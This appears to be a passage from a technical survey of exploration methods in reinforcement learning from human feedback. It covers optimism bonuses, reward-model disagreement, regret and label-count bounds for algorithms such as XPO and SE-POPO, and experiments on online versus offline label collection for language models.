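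With high probability, once the bonus is added, each one-step estimate is at least the true value and exceeds it by at most twice the bonus. Optimism can therefore lead the policy to a bad action only where the bonus is large, and each visit shrinks the bonus by adding a term to Λ. Cai and colleagues use this to prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than √(d²L³T), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.

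However, OPPO's bonus covers only uncertainty about the environment. The algorithm observes the whole reward function in every episode, so it doesn't need to explore to learn the reward. At the last step no further state follows, so φ and the bonus are both zero. For an assistant that gives one answer and stops, the published algorithm therefore adds no bonus and optimises only the proxy reward. The guarantee allows the reward function to change arbitrarily between episodes, as a reward model does when new labels arrive, but it bounds regret relative to those changing functions, not the true reward.

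To cover uncertainty about the reward, step 3 can use μ + kσ in place of the observed reward. Suppose the policy starts by producing A, B and C a third of the time each, α is 1, and the estimates stay fixed for ten updates:

| Reward used in the update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 88% | 12% | 0.004% |
| Estimate + 1 standard deviation | 11% | 84% | 4% |
| Estimate + 2 standard deviations | 0.03% | 12% | 88% |

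Without a bonus, the policy produces C about once in 25,000 attempts, although the posterior probability that C is best is still 14 per cent. A gap like this distinguishes collapse from justified convergence, whether or not the proxy levels off.

The bonus for C also has to act before the policy narrows, because a policy gradient learns only from behaviour that the policy has sampled. Once C has become this rare, only about one in 25 batches of 1,000 answers contains it, and the bonus has no effect in the others. If the bonus acts too late, the developers have to get examples of C from somewhere else.

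### Disagreement between reward models as a bonus

Earlier deep-learning methods explored whatever was new in the environment. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trained several models to predict the next state and rewarded the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differed. *B-Pref* (2021) describes a phase before any labels arrive, in which a robot earns reward for visiting a wide range of states. This provides varied clips for the first comparisons, but a state can be new even when its reward is not uncertain.

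Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement about the reward instead. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and optimises

mean reward + b₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ · standard deviation,

where t is the training step, b₀ the initial weight of the bonus and ρ the rate at which it decays. This is optimism with a shrinking k. They tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, with error-free labels from a program, and it improved learning more than three bonuses based on novelty in the environment did. With 5,000 labels, for instance, the success rate at opening a drawer rose from 94 to 99 per cent. At unlocking a door it rose from 66 to 80 per cent, but over five runs the standard deviation was about 40 points with or without the bonus, so that difference could easily be chance.

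Like a fixed labelling schedule, the fixed decay does not adjust when the policy reaches unfamiliar behaviour. Liang and colleagues expect the standard deviation to fall towards zero as labels accumulate, so a separate decay is partly redundant when the ensemble is well calibrated. An error that all the ensemble members share does not produce a bonus.

A bonus for reward uncertainty also has to be coordinated with the query rule, so that the behaviour it encourages gets judged. In the bandit problems above, choosing an option reveals its reward, which corrects an optimistic estimate. A policy trained on a learned reward, however, can produce C thousands of times without reducing the uncertainty about C's reward, and it keeps receiving the bonus until somebody judges C or something similar.

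Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, close that loop for policies that give a single answer. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a preference label and refits the reward model to all labels so far. It then adds a bonus for reward uncertainty and moves to the policy that is best under the raised reward, with a penalty for distance from the starting policy. For a pair of answers, the uncertainty is

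U = max |difference between two reward functions' gaps on this pair| / √(ξ + the sum of their squared differences on past pairs),

where the maximum runs over pairs of candidate reward functions and ξ is a small constant. U is large when two reward functions agree about everything people have judged and disagree about this pair. The bonus for one answer averages a capped multiple of U over comparisons with the current policy's answers.

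Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound for this algorithm, assuming that the true reward is in a finite list of candidates. They acknowledge that computing U in every round can be demanding. Their alternative algorithm avoids this and explores according to how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

### One sampled reward, or a second policy

A policy optimiser applies Thompson sampling by drawing one member of an ensemble of reward models, or one epistemic index, and using its scores as the reward for a whole episode. Keeping the same draw throughout the episode matters in long tasks. Suppose a robot has to take ten consecutive steps towards C before anyone can judge a clip of it, and 14 per cent of draws favour C. Drawing once per episode gets the robot there in 14 per cent of episodes. Drawing afresh at every step gets it there in fewer than three episodes in a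 billion, because all ten draws have to favour C.

This is difficult because each sampled reward needs a policy that is good at pursuing it. IDRL maintains a set of such policies, which explains much of its 40-hour running time. For text, an approximation that takes less compute is to generate many answers from one policy and pick the one that a sampled reward model scores highest, but this finds only answers the policy already produces.

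Developers can also train a separate exploring policy, whose answers go to labellers and never to users. The exploring policy can then seek out uncertain answers while the main policy optimises only the estimated reward. In the example, the lower estimates of B and C then no longer matter for regret, but B is still better to ask about than C. An exact answer about B would raise the expected reward of each later use by 0.115, compared with 0.083 for C and less than 0.001 for A. As with option E earlier, much of the uncertainty about C is only about how bad it is.

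A second large policy adds a lot of computation, and its behaviour can drift so far that labels on it give little information about the main policy. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues pair current and previous policies, which takes less computation. Asghari and colleagues leave the policy's training objective largely unchanged and use disagreement among 100 heads to select responses for queries. A separate policy has less benefit for a robot, because the robot still has to carry out the exploratory behaviour, with any harm that involves.

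### How far to move from the starting policy

Penalties for leaving the starting policy work against exploration. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If β is 0.1 and one answer starts out a million times less likely than another, its reward has to be higher by 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4, before the two become equally likely. A bonus of one standard deviation will often be too small for that. But most extremely unlikely answers are nonsense, and an ensemble's reward estimates may well differ more on nonsense than on anything else, so the penalty also helps stop the bonus from pushing the policy towards nonsense.

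A badly designed bonus can have no effect on the policy under the KL penalty. Several methods for language models add a bonus without estimating uncertainty. They train the reward model both to fit the labels and to make the best achievable value of "reward minus KL penalty" as high as possible. This is meant to raise the rewards of answers whose quality the labels don't settle. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that it leads to the same policies as training without the bonus. The best achievable value is β log Σ π_start(y) exp(r(y)/β), so adding a constant to every answer's reward can raise it without limit while leaving the fit to the labels and the policy unchanged. Under some other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the starting policy already gives often. The methods had worked in practice because their implementations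 used approximations that depart from the theory.

Li and colleagues' own bonus lowers the probability of answers that the starting policy tends to produce, which leaves more probability for other answers. They apply it only to answers that lost a comparison, so that it does not suppress preferred ones. In tests with labels from a reward model, the trained policies sampled more answers that were unlikely under the starting policy, though the share of distinct four-word sequences hardly changed, rising from 84.2 per cent to at most 84.5. The bonus worked when it was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main training loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning, and smaller ones had no effect.

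The gain was clearer in mathematics, where the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. Given 16 attempts at each problem in three separate test sets, models trained with the bonus solved between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent on average, compared with 56.9 per cent without it. A program checked the answers in training, so this experiment shows that the bonus helps find rare good answers when the reward is known. But rarity is a poor substitute for reward uncertainty, because a rare answer can be obviously bad or merely reworded, and a common one can be wrongly scored. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that attaches optimistic bonuses to final outcomes, which avoids rewarding a new phrasing of the same result.

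Developers who want to go further from the starting policy can lower the penalty β or reset the reference, which means making the current policy the new starting point and training again. In theory, training k times with resets gives the same policy as training once with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the two approaches reached equivalent proxy rewards in experiments, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to the dynamics of optimisation, which the formula for the final policy leaves out. At each reset, an optimiser that collects labels can also request labels for the new behaviour before the policy moves further.

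## What can be proved about regret and the number of questions

An experiment can show that a query rule or an exploration bonus helped on certain tasks, but not how many labels it will need on a new task. Theorems give limits on that number that hold for every task of a given kind. For comparison labels, the limits depend on the number of features, the variety of possible policies and, most steeply, the range of the reward.

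### Three separate promises

A theorem can guarantee low total regret during training, a near-optimal final policy after a stated number of labels, or few queries. Suppose a robot trains for 1,000 episodes and has ten gaits, one worth 1 per episode and the others worth 0. If people compare clips of the gaits without making mistakes, nine comparisons are enough to find the best gait.

| Scheme | Total regret | Final gait | Labels |
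|---|---|---|---|
| Try each gait once, compare the clips, then use the best | 9 | Best | 9 |
| Do the same, but keep requesting a comparison after every episode | 9 | Best | 999 |
| Use random gaits for 500 episodes, then compare one clip of each | 450 on average | Best | 9 |
| Pick a gait at random and never ask | 900 on average | Best 10% of the time | 0 |

If the total regret over T episodes is R, a policy picked at random from those that ran has an expected regret of R/T, so low total regret implies that such a policy is close to the best on average. For example, a robot that immediately settled on a gait worth 0.99 would lose only 10 over 1,000 episodes, and its policy would be within 0.01 of the best. A good final policy does not imply low regret, since the third scheme ends with the best gait after losing 450.

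### Regret from comparisons of whole runs

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove a bound on total regret. In each of T rounds, their learner chooses two policies, runs each for one episode of L steps and receives one label on which run was better. A known function φ turns each run into d features, and the run's score is the sum of these features with unknown weights. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the two scores. Both policies count towards regret:

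R_T = Σ_t [ s(π*) − (s(π₁) + s(π₂))/2 ],

where s(π) is the expected score of a policy, π* is the best policy, and π₁ and π₂ are the two policies in round t. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all labels so far.
2. Keep every policy that could still be best, which means that no other policy outscores it by more than the uncertainty about their difference.
3. From these candidates, choose the two whose expected features differ most in directions that past comparisons cover poorly.
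4. Run both policies, get the label and update the record of past comparisons.

IDRL chooses its pair of policies in a similar way, but from a few sampled candidates, whereas here the candidates include every policy that the labels have not ruled out. As the labels cover more directions, all the remaining candidates get close to the best policy, which limits the regret of running them.

If the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, regret grows no faster than

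κ d √T,

up to logarithmic factors and for fixed limits on the sizes of the features and weights. The constant κ is the largest value of 1/slope on the Bradley–Terry curve over all permitted score gaps. If the learner also has to learn the environment, the theorem adds two terms,

L²√(|S||A|dT) + L^{3/2}|S|√(|A|dT),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

When the bound on total regret grows as √T, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles that bound and halves the bound on average regret per round. No algorithm can achieve a much better dependence on d and T, because a known lower bound for a simpler problem also grows as d√T.

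However, this algorithm requests a label in every round, so its regret bound does not limit the number of queries. The same analysis would support a stopping test, although the paper does not include one. The learner could stop asking once its uncertainty about every pair of candidates is small enough that any candidate must be within ε of the best. By the counting argument behind the regret bound, this takes at most about κ²d²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. Each later round could then add up to ε to the regret. A √T bound requires keeping that loss down to 1/√T per round, which would again take a number of labels proportional to T, so this argument does not give both the lowest regret and a small number of queries.

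The algorithm also isn't practical for large problems, because step 3 searches over pairs of policies. A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, so the number of policies grows faster than exponentially.

### A policy optimiser that refits its reward in phases

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, come closest to a theory of a policy optimiser that learns its reward as it goes. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their algorithm knows neither the reward nor the environment at the start, and it works in N phases:

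1. Run the newest policy and add the features it visits to a record of what all policies so far have covered.
2. Collect m comparisons, each between a run based on the policies so far and a run of a fixed baseline policy.
3. Fit the reward to these labels.
4. Give a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest return possible, to every state and action whose features the record covers poorly. Give no bonus elsewhere.
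5. Make U policy-gradient updates against the fitted reward plus the bonus, with n sampling steps in each update.

The output is a random choice among the policies from all phases. With high probability, its expected return falls short of the best by at most about

e + C₁/√U + C₂√N/n^{1/4} + C₃√(Nd)/m^{1/4} + C₄d/N.

The first term, e, is the error that remains if the features cannot fully represent how good each action is. The other terms come from too few updates, samples, labels and phases, and C₁ to C₄ collect the remaining constants. More phases reduce the last term but increase the two before it. By this formula, halving both the label term and the phase term takes twice as many phases and 64 times as many labels per phase, or 128 times as many labels in total. This is a worst-case limit, and actual training may need far fewer labels.

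Du and colleagues use the theorem to explain why a small amount of human feedback can be enough. Their algorithm fits the reward once per phase and then uses it for U updates, so if m and n are similar, the number of labels is about 1/U of the number of sampled runs. The number of labels can still be large. In their test environment, which had 22 states and five actions, 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons each add up to 75,000 labels. With 50 updates per phase, the formula for the total number of runs gives about 7.7 million, so about 1 per cent of runs are labelled.

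The theorem also requires a suitable baseline policy. If the baseline always behaved like the policy under test, their features would cancel in every comparison and the labels would provide almost no information about the reward. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the feature differences between the two policies' runs vary at least in proportion to the baseline's features.

The result extends to rewards represented by two-layer neural networks, with an added error that shrinks as the network's width to the power −1/16, so halving this error takes a network 65,536 times as wide. Both versions fix the number of comparisons in each phase in advance, so neither tests whether the next policy change needs more labels.

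### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Much of the theory for language models builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If π is the best policy for some reward r, then

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_start(y)] + V,

where V is the best achievable value of reward minus penalty and is the same for all answers to a question. V cancels in a comparison, so the policy itself determines how probable each label is. DPO minimises

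L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π_start(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_start(y₋)] ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}), y₊ is the preferred answer in a pair and y₋ the other.

DPO can collect its labels online by sampling both answers from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail for a very long time even if only two answers are possible. When β is 0.01, their theorem implies that for some starting policy there is a constant probability that every policy in the first 134,000 rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. This happens when the starting policy gives the better answer so rarely that it is never sampled in those rounds, and so never labelled.

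Their algorithm, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with an answer ỹ from the starting policy in each round. It then chooses the next policy by minimising

L(π) + α Σ log π(ỹ),

where the sum runs over the starting policy's answers so far and α sets the strength of exploration. Like the bonus of Li, Oh and Li, the added term lowers the probability of these answers. It is a form of optimism, because the formula for r implies that a policy gives ỹ a low probability when V is high compared with the reward of ỹ. The term therefore favours policies that would be best if much better answers existed, as long as the labels allow it. Adding a constant to every reward raises V and the reward of ỹ equally, so the term avoids the flaw that Li, Oh and Li found in a bonus on V alone.

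The guarantee depends on how different the permitted policies can be. Xie and colleagues measure this by coverability, the smallest number C for which some single distribution μ satisfies

π(y) ≤ C · μ(y) for every answer y and every permitted policy π.

With two possible answers, C is at most 2, since μ can give each a probability of one half. This holds even if the starting policy gives the better answer only once in a million attempts. Earlier guarantees used the starting policy in place of μ, so their version of C could be as large as a million in this case.

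After T labels, the best of the XPO policies falls short of the optimum, measured as reward minus KL penalty, by at most about

(V_max + R_max) · e^{2R_max} · √( C log(|Π|T/δ) / T ),

up to further logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of the reward, V_max limits how far β log[π(y)/π_start(y)] can be from zero, |Π| is the number of permitted policies and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Choosing the best policy takes separate validation data.

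For a fixed reward range, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels. Increasing the range by 1 multiplies the number of labels by e⁴, or about 55. At a range of 5, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the bound is useless for deciding how many labels to collect.

### Why large reward gaps need so many labels

The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry curve, which is nearly flat when one answer is much better than the other. Under the standard approximation, n comparisons of the same pair give an estimate of the reward gap with a standard error of 1/√(n · slope). The table shows how many comparisons bring the standard error down to 0.5:

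| True gap | Worse answer wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 89 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 602 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,027 | 88,114 |

A person who sees the pair 100 times will probably never pick the worse answer, whether the gap is 5 or 10, so their choices probably won't show which gap it is. The bound of Pacchiano and colleagues includes this effect in its constant κ, which is about 150 if the largest permitted gap is 5 and about 22,000 if it is 10. In the bound of Du and colleagues, C₃ contains √κ, so the number of labels grows as κ². Their gaps are between the total rewards of whole runs, so longer tasks can make κ larger.

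Policy optimisation often does not require the exact size of a large reward gap. Suppose the starting policy's answer is worth 0, the current policy's answer 5 and a third answer 6. People choose the second answer over the first 99.3 per cent of the time and the third over the first 99.8 per cent of the time. It would take about 2,800 comparisons with the first answer in total for the expected difference between these rates to reach 1.645 standard errors, a common threshold for 95 per cent confidence. If people compare the second and third answers directly, they choose the third 73 per cent of the time, and about 10 comparisons reach the same threshold.

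XPO always compares the current policy's answers with answers from the starting policy, so the comparisons become less informative as the current policy improves. But Xie and colleagues show that sampling both answers from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. A good scheme therefore needs comparison answers that improve with the policy without restricting exploration.

### Raising the standard in stages

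Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, resolve this by updating the comparison policy at intervals. Xie and colleagues had described the exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The new algorithm, SE-POPO, has a bound that grows only as a power of the reward range:

1. Use the starting policy as the first comparison policy.
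2. For T rounds, compare one answer from the current policy with one from the comparison policy. After each label, update the current policy with the DPO loss and a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the comparison policy.
3. Pick one of the policies from these rounds at random and make it the next comparison policy.
4. Repeat this for as many stages as the reward range, rounded up.

Within a stage, the proof bounds preference regret, the shortfall in win rate against the comparison policy. This can be small even if the reward is far from its best, because both a good answer and an excellent one almost always beat a poor one. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. If an answer y beats the comparison answer y′ by at most 1 in reward, then

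r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where y* is the best answer. If y beats y′ by more than 1, the lemma does not apply, but the policy has then already improved on the comparison policy by a useful amount.

Suppose, for example, that the best answer is worth 6, the starting answer is worth 0, and each stage finds an answer whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of the best possible. The first stage compares answers with the starting answer. The best answer wins 99.8 per cent of these comparisons, so the stage finds one that wins at least 94.8 per cent and is therefore worth at least 2.9. The second stage uses that answer for comparison and finds one worth at least 5.2, and the third reaches at least 5.8 in the same way. Guaranteeing 5.8 in a single stage, using only the starting answer for comparison, would require a win rate within about 0.05 percentage points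 of the best.

To get within ε of the best reward, SE-POPO needs at most about

d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε²

labels, up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Doubling the reward range multiplies this by 128. At a range of 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million for the exponential factor in the XPO bound. The other factors in the two bounds differ, so these figures show how fast the bounds grow rather than how many labels each method would use.

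The dimension d may hide part of the difficulty. The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of d features. Even when the reward is linear in a few features, the Bradley–Terry curve can make the probabilities nonlinear in them, so d may have to be much larger. Chen and colleagues extend the result beyond linear functions by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity. The guarantee also requires a KL penalty that weakens as the number of rounds grows, and a best policy that is not too far from the starting one.

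### A bonus from past comparisons

XPO and SE-POPO explore without calculating how uncertain the reward of a particular answer is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add such a calculation in a method called DEPO. They represent each pair of answers by the difference ψ between their feature vectors and compute

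b = width · √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ),

which is the uncertainty about a reward gap in the Bayesian linear model times a constant, with H again built from past comparisons. In theory, DEPO adds b to the predicted gap before calculating the win rate, so the policy gets a larger bonus for pairs unlike those people have judged.

Zhang and colleagues bound the preference regret and claim that the bound can be tighter when the comparisons cover all directions well. If the average of ψψᵀ is at least q in every direction, the main part of the exploration cost is

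e^{O(B)} √(dT/q), compared with e^{O(B)} d√T in general,

where B limits the length of the reward weights. But the theorem also assumes that ψ has length at most 1. The average of ψψᵀ over d directions then adds up to at most 1, so q cannot exceed 1/d. At that value the two expressions are equal, and for any smaller q the first is larger. The special bound therefore never grows more slowly than the general one. It also keeps an exponential dependence on the size of the reward, and it covers win rates rather than the reward itself.

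It is also hard to see how b could account for much of an improvement in the practical version, which calculates b only for past pairs. For these pairs, b does not depend on the policy being trained, so it can affect training only by shifting the point at which the algorithm takes the slope of σ. The recommended setting makes a typical b about 0.02, which changes that slope by at most 2 per cent, although b is larger for unusual pairs.

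### Small gains in the experiments

All three language-model methods were tested on versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, over three rounds of training, with labels from a preference model instead of people. Zhang and colleagues report these results after the third round:

| Method | Win rate on held-out questions | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 |
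| SE-POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 |

On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, another language model judges the answers, and the scores are corrected for length. Chen and colleagues' figures for the first three methods are within 0.2 points of these. In a separate test by Xie and colleagues, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 27.3, but they warn that a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. The order of the methods matches the theory, but most differences between neighbouring methods are smaller than this variation between seeds.

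The bonuses also made answers slightly longer, from an average length of 2,257 on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO to 2,358 for SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in their implementation, which leaves out the part of the bonus that would require new answers from the policy during each update. They expect the full version to reduce the effect but could not run it.

A test of the comparison policy supports the theory more directly. Chen and colleagues ran DPO with both answers from the current policy, and again with one answer from the starting policy. After three rounds, the win rates against the starting model were close, at 91.2 and 89.4 per cent respectively, but the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table swaps the two rewards, as the paper's main results and discussion show.) Policies with similar win rates against a weak opponent can therefore differ considerably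 in reward.

DEPO did better in programming, where the labels came from running the code on test cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often its first attempt solved a problem. On medium problems, the rate was 18.8 per cent for DEPO, 15.2 for XPO and 14.5 for DPO. On hard problems it was 9.7, 9.4 and 8.7 per cent.

These comparisons use the same number of training rounds for every method and do not vary the reward range, so they do not test whether SE-POPO needs fewer labels than the other methods as the range grows, which is the main difference between the theorems.

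### What the theorems take for granted

The bounds hold only if the model of the labels is correct. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong even on the clearest pairs, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the estimated reward gap under a plain Bradley–Terry model is at most 2.9, however much two answers differ.

The set of candidate rewards or policies also has to contain the right one, or the proof has to allow for the error, as Du and colleagues do for their features. A larger set is more likely to contain it but needs more labels, because the bounds include the logarithm of the set's size. For the policies that a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can represent, log |Π| is about 89 billion. The bounds multiply this by 100 to get within 0.1 of the best policy, before any factor for the reward range. Finer measures of the set's size may give smaller numbers, but the bounds as stated cannot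 be used to decide how many labels to collect for a language model. They are more useful for comparing designs, for example by showing that the choice of comparison policy matters.

Another assumption is that the learner can solve the optimisation problem in each round. The XPO loss is differentiable, so the learner can use standard training methods, but the exploration term makes the loss non-convex, and training may stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as the KL penalty weakens, which also gives the policy more freedom to explore.

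Preferences have to stay the same throughout training, because the algorithms treat old and new labels as evidence about one reward function. In the earlier example with two hypotheses about A and B, cancelling a lead of 1,000 labels for A takes 1,000 labels for B. If people changed their minds, the policy could keep following the old preference for a long time.

Finally, the learner must be able to recover from mistakes. Each new episode or question gives it a fresh start, and a regret bound limits only the total loss. With every constant equal to 1, a √T bound over a million episodes would allow 1,000 episodes to lose a full unit of reward each, or a single episode to lose 1,000.

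## Measurements with language models

The bounds in these theorems are too loose to predict how many labels a language model needs, so the number has to come from experiments. Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, compared offline, periodic and online collection. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. All of those labels came from a simulated rater, however, and groups that tested other selection rules found smaller gains or none.

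### Four ways of collecting labels

The policy was a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, already trained on example answers. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers and picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. Training used 200,000 different prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, in batches of 64, with one label per prompt.

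To measure performance, the researchers took 1,000 further prompts and averaged the simulator's probability of preferring the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. They call this the win rate. The four variants differ in where the labelled answers come from and how training uses the labels:

| Variant | Source of the answers | Pair sent for a label | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random answers | Fit the reward model to all labels, then train the policy |
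| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Two random answers | Retrain both from the start on all labels so far |
| Online | Current policy | Two random answers out of 16 | Adjust both after every batch |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of 16 answers on which 100 heads disagree most | As online, and also adjust the heads |

A period of 400 batches uses 25,600 labels, so 200,000 labels are enough for about eight rounds. Shorter rounds give a better policy but require retraining more often, which soon takes too much computation. The online variants avoid this extra computation because they never restart training.

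### One update

In the information-directed variant, each batch goes through five steps:

1. Sample 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. At every position, sampling is limited to the five most probable tokens (words or parts of words).
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, compute the probability under each head that one answer beats the other. Query the pair for which this probability has the largest variance.
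3. Update the reward model and the heads with the 64 labels.
4. Update the policy on the labelled pair for each prompt, and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
5. Take 64 more prompts, sample 16 answers to each, and update the policy on the best and worst answers and on the second-best and second-worst. This step uses no labels.

A batch produces 2,048 answers and 256 pairs for training the policy, but only 64 labels. The reward model supplies the training signal for all 256 pairs, which is one way the method learns more from each label.

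For an answer y compared with another answer y′, the policy moves in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(y) − β ∇ KL(anchor ‖ π),

where p is the estimated probability that y beats y′ and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each pair enters the update twice, once in each order. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own past parameters. It slows sudden changes but lets the policy travel a long way over time, whereas a penalty towards the starting policy keeps pulling it back.

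The small positive number ε, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, prevents the win rate from collapsing during training. In their experiments, the win rate of earlier online algorithms rose for a while and then fell as training continued. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the drop, but neither worked as well as the nudge. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from labels, without a reward model, but could not make this competitive.

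Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small term has this effect, but the formula offers a possible reason. Suppose p is 0.8. Without the nudge, the better answer gets a signal of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. In a policy that stores one adjustable score per answer, this raises one score, lowers the other and leaves the rest unchanged. If the worse answer was the more probable of the two, some of the probability it loses goes to unsampled answers, including nonsense. With an ε of 0.01, the signals become +0.31 and −0.29, which slightly favours both sampled answers over everything else. The nudge would average out to zero if answers were drawn at random from the full policy, but because sampling is limited to five tokens, on average it raises the combined probability of those five. If this is the mechanism, the nudge protects training by reducing variety, and too large a nudge would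 hinder exploration.

### What the variance rule selects

The variance of the predicted choice is zero for a known tie, because every head predicts an even split. It is also small when the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose half the heads estimate the reward gap between two answers at 3 and the other half at 6. They predict that the better answer wins 95 or 99.8 per cent of the time, so a label would hardly show which half is right. For a second pair, half the heads estimate the gap at −0.5 and half at +0.5, which gives 38 and 62 per cent. The rule queries the second pair, although the heads' reward estimates differ less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats query choice as a problem of experimental design, gives the same general advice.

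Despite its name, this variant is not the information-directed sampling of Russo and Van Roy. Its rule does not weigh information against regret or check whether either answer could be the best. It also makes one query for every prompt, however settled the comparison is.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. Out of 16 answers, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." They computed these variances with the initial reward model, before any labels had arrived. The heads were still random, so their disagreement could only reflect how differently the network represented the two answers. The example therefore shows that the rule finds answers with different meanings from the start, which is useful, but not that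 the heads have learned where the reward is uncertain.

### How much of the saving comes from asking better questions

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed variant with offline training. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each of the four variants and conclude that online learning and guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they do not quantify each gain separately.

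Besides getting its labels from a different source than the offline variant, the online variant has the nudge, trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 answers instead of random pairs, and adds a second batch of unlabelled prompts to each update. An offline method could adopt at least the last two changes, so part of the gain may come from better policy training rather than fresher labels.

The step from online to information-directed collection is easier to interpret. It changes which pair is sent for a label and replaces the reward model's linear output layer with a small network. The small network did not help the other variants. However, the policy also trains on the labelled pair, so the variance rule affects the training data of both the policy and the reward model.

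The researchers also project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected offline, a thousandfold gain. No run used a million labels. The projection comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each method. Setting the two fitted curves equal shows that the gain grows as n^(k−1), where k is the ratio of the two values of b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, k has to be about 2.2. If k were 10 per cent lower or higher, with the gain at 20,000 labels unchanged, the projected gain would be about 430 or 2,300. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times more labels than anyone collected. And the formula assumes that both methods eventually approach a win rate of 100 per cent. If the online method levelled off earlier, the gain would shrink, and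 if only the offline method did, no number of offline labels might be enough to match it.

### The same idea with a fixed policy

Part of the same team had reported a similar saving two years earlier without training a policy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept a small language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a reward model on top of it. For each prompt, they sampled 100 answers from the language model and chose two for the simulated rater. To test the reward model, they again sampled 100 answers and returned the one with the highest estimated reward.

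They compared four ways of choosing the two answers. Passive exploration picked two at random. Boltzmann exploration favoured answers with high estimated rewards and ignored uncertainty. Infomax picked the pair for which the predicted choice varied most across ten small networks, the variance rule that Asghari and colleagues later used. Double Thompson sampling drew two of the ten networks at random and picked the highest-scoring answer under each, drawing again if both answers were the same.

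Double Thompson sampling matched the performance of 30,000 passively collected labels with about a tenth as many. The policy was fixed, so updating it during collection played no part in this reduction. Some of the reduction may have come from collecting labels on better answers, but Boltzmann exploration also does this and performed much worse, so the uncertainty estimates seem to have helped. In one example, the simulator preferred the first of two answers 57.5 per cent of the time. Both methods underrated that answer at some point, but after 40,000 labels only double Thompson sampling had corrected the error.

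Infomax did very well early in training but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps gathering information about answers already known to be poor. The 2026 method uses this variance rule, which performed worse in 2024, and none of its four variants uses double Thompson sampling. The variance rule may work better when the policy improves during collection, because a better policy produces fewer poor answers to ask about. A direct comparison of the two rules would show whether an even larger saving is possible.

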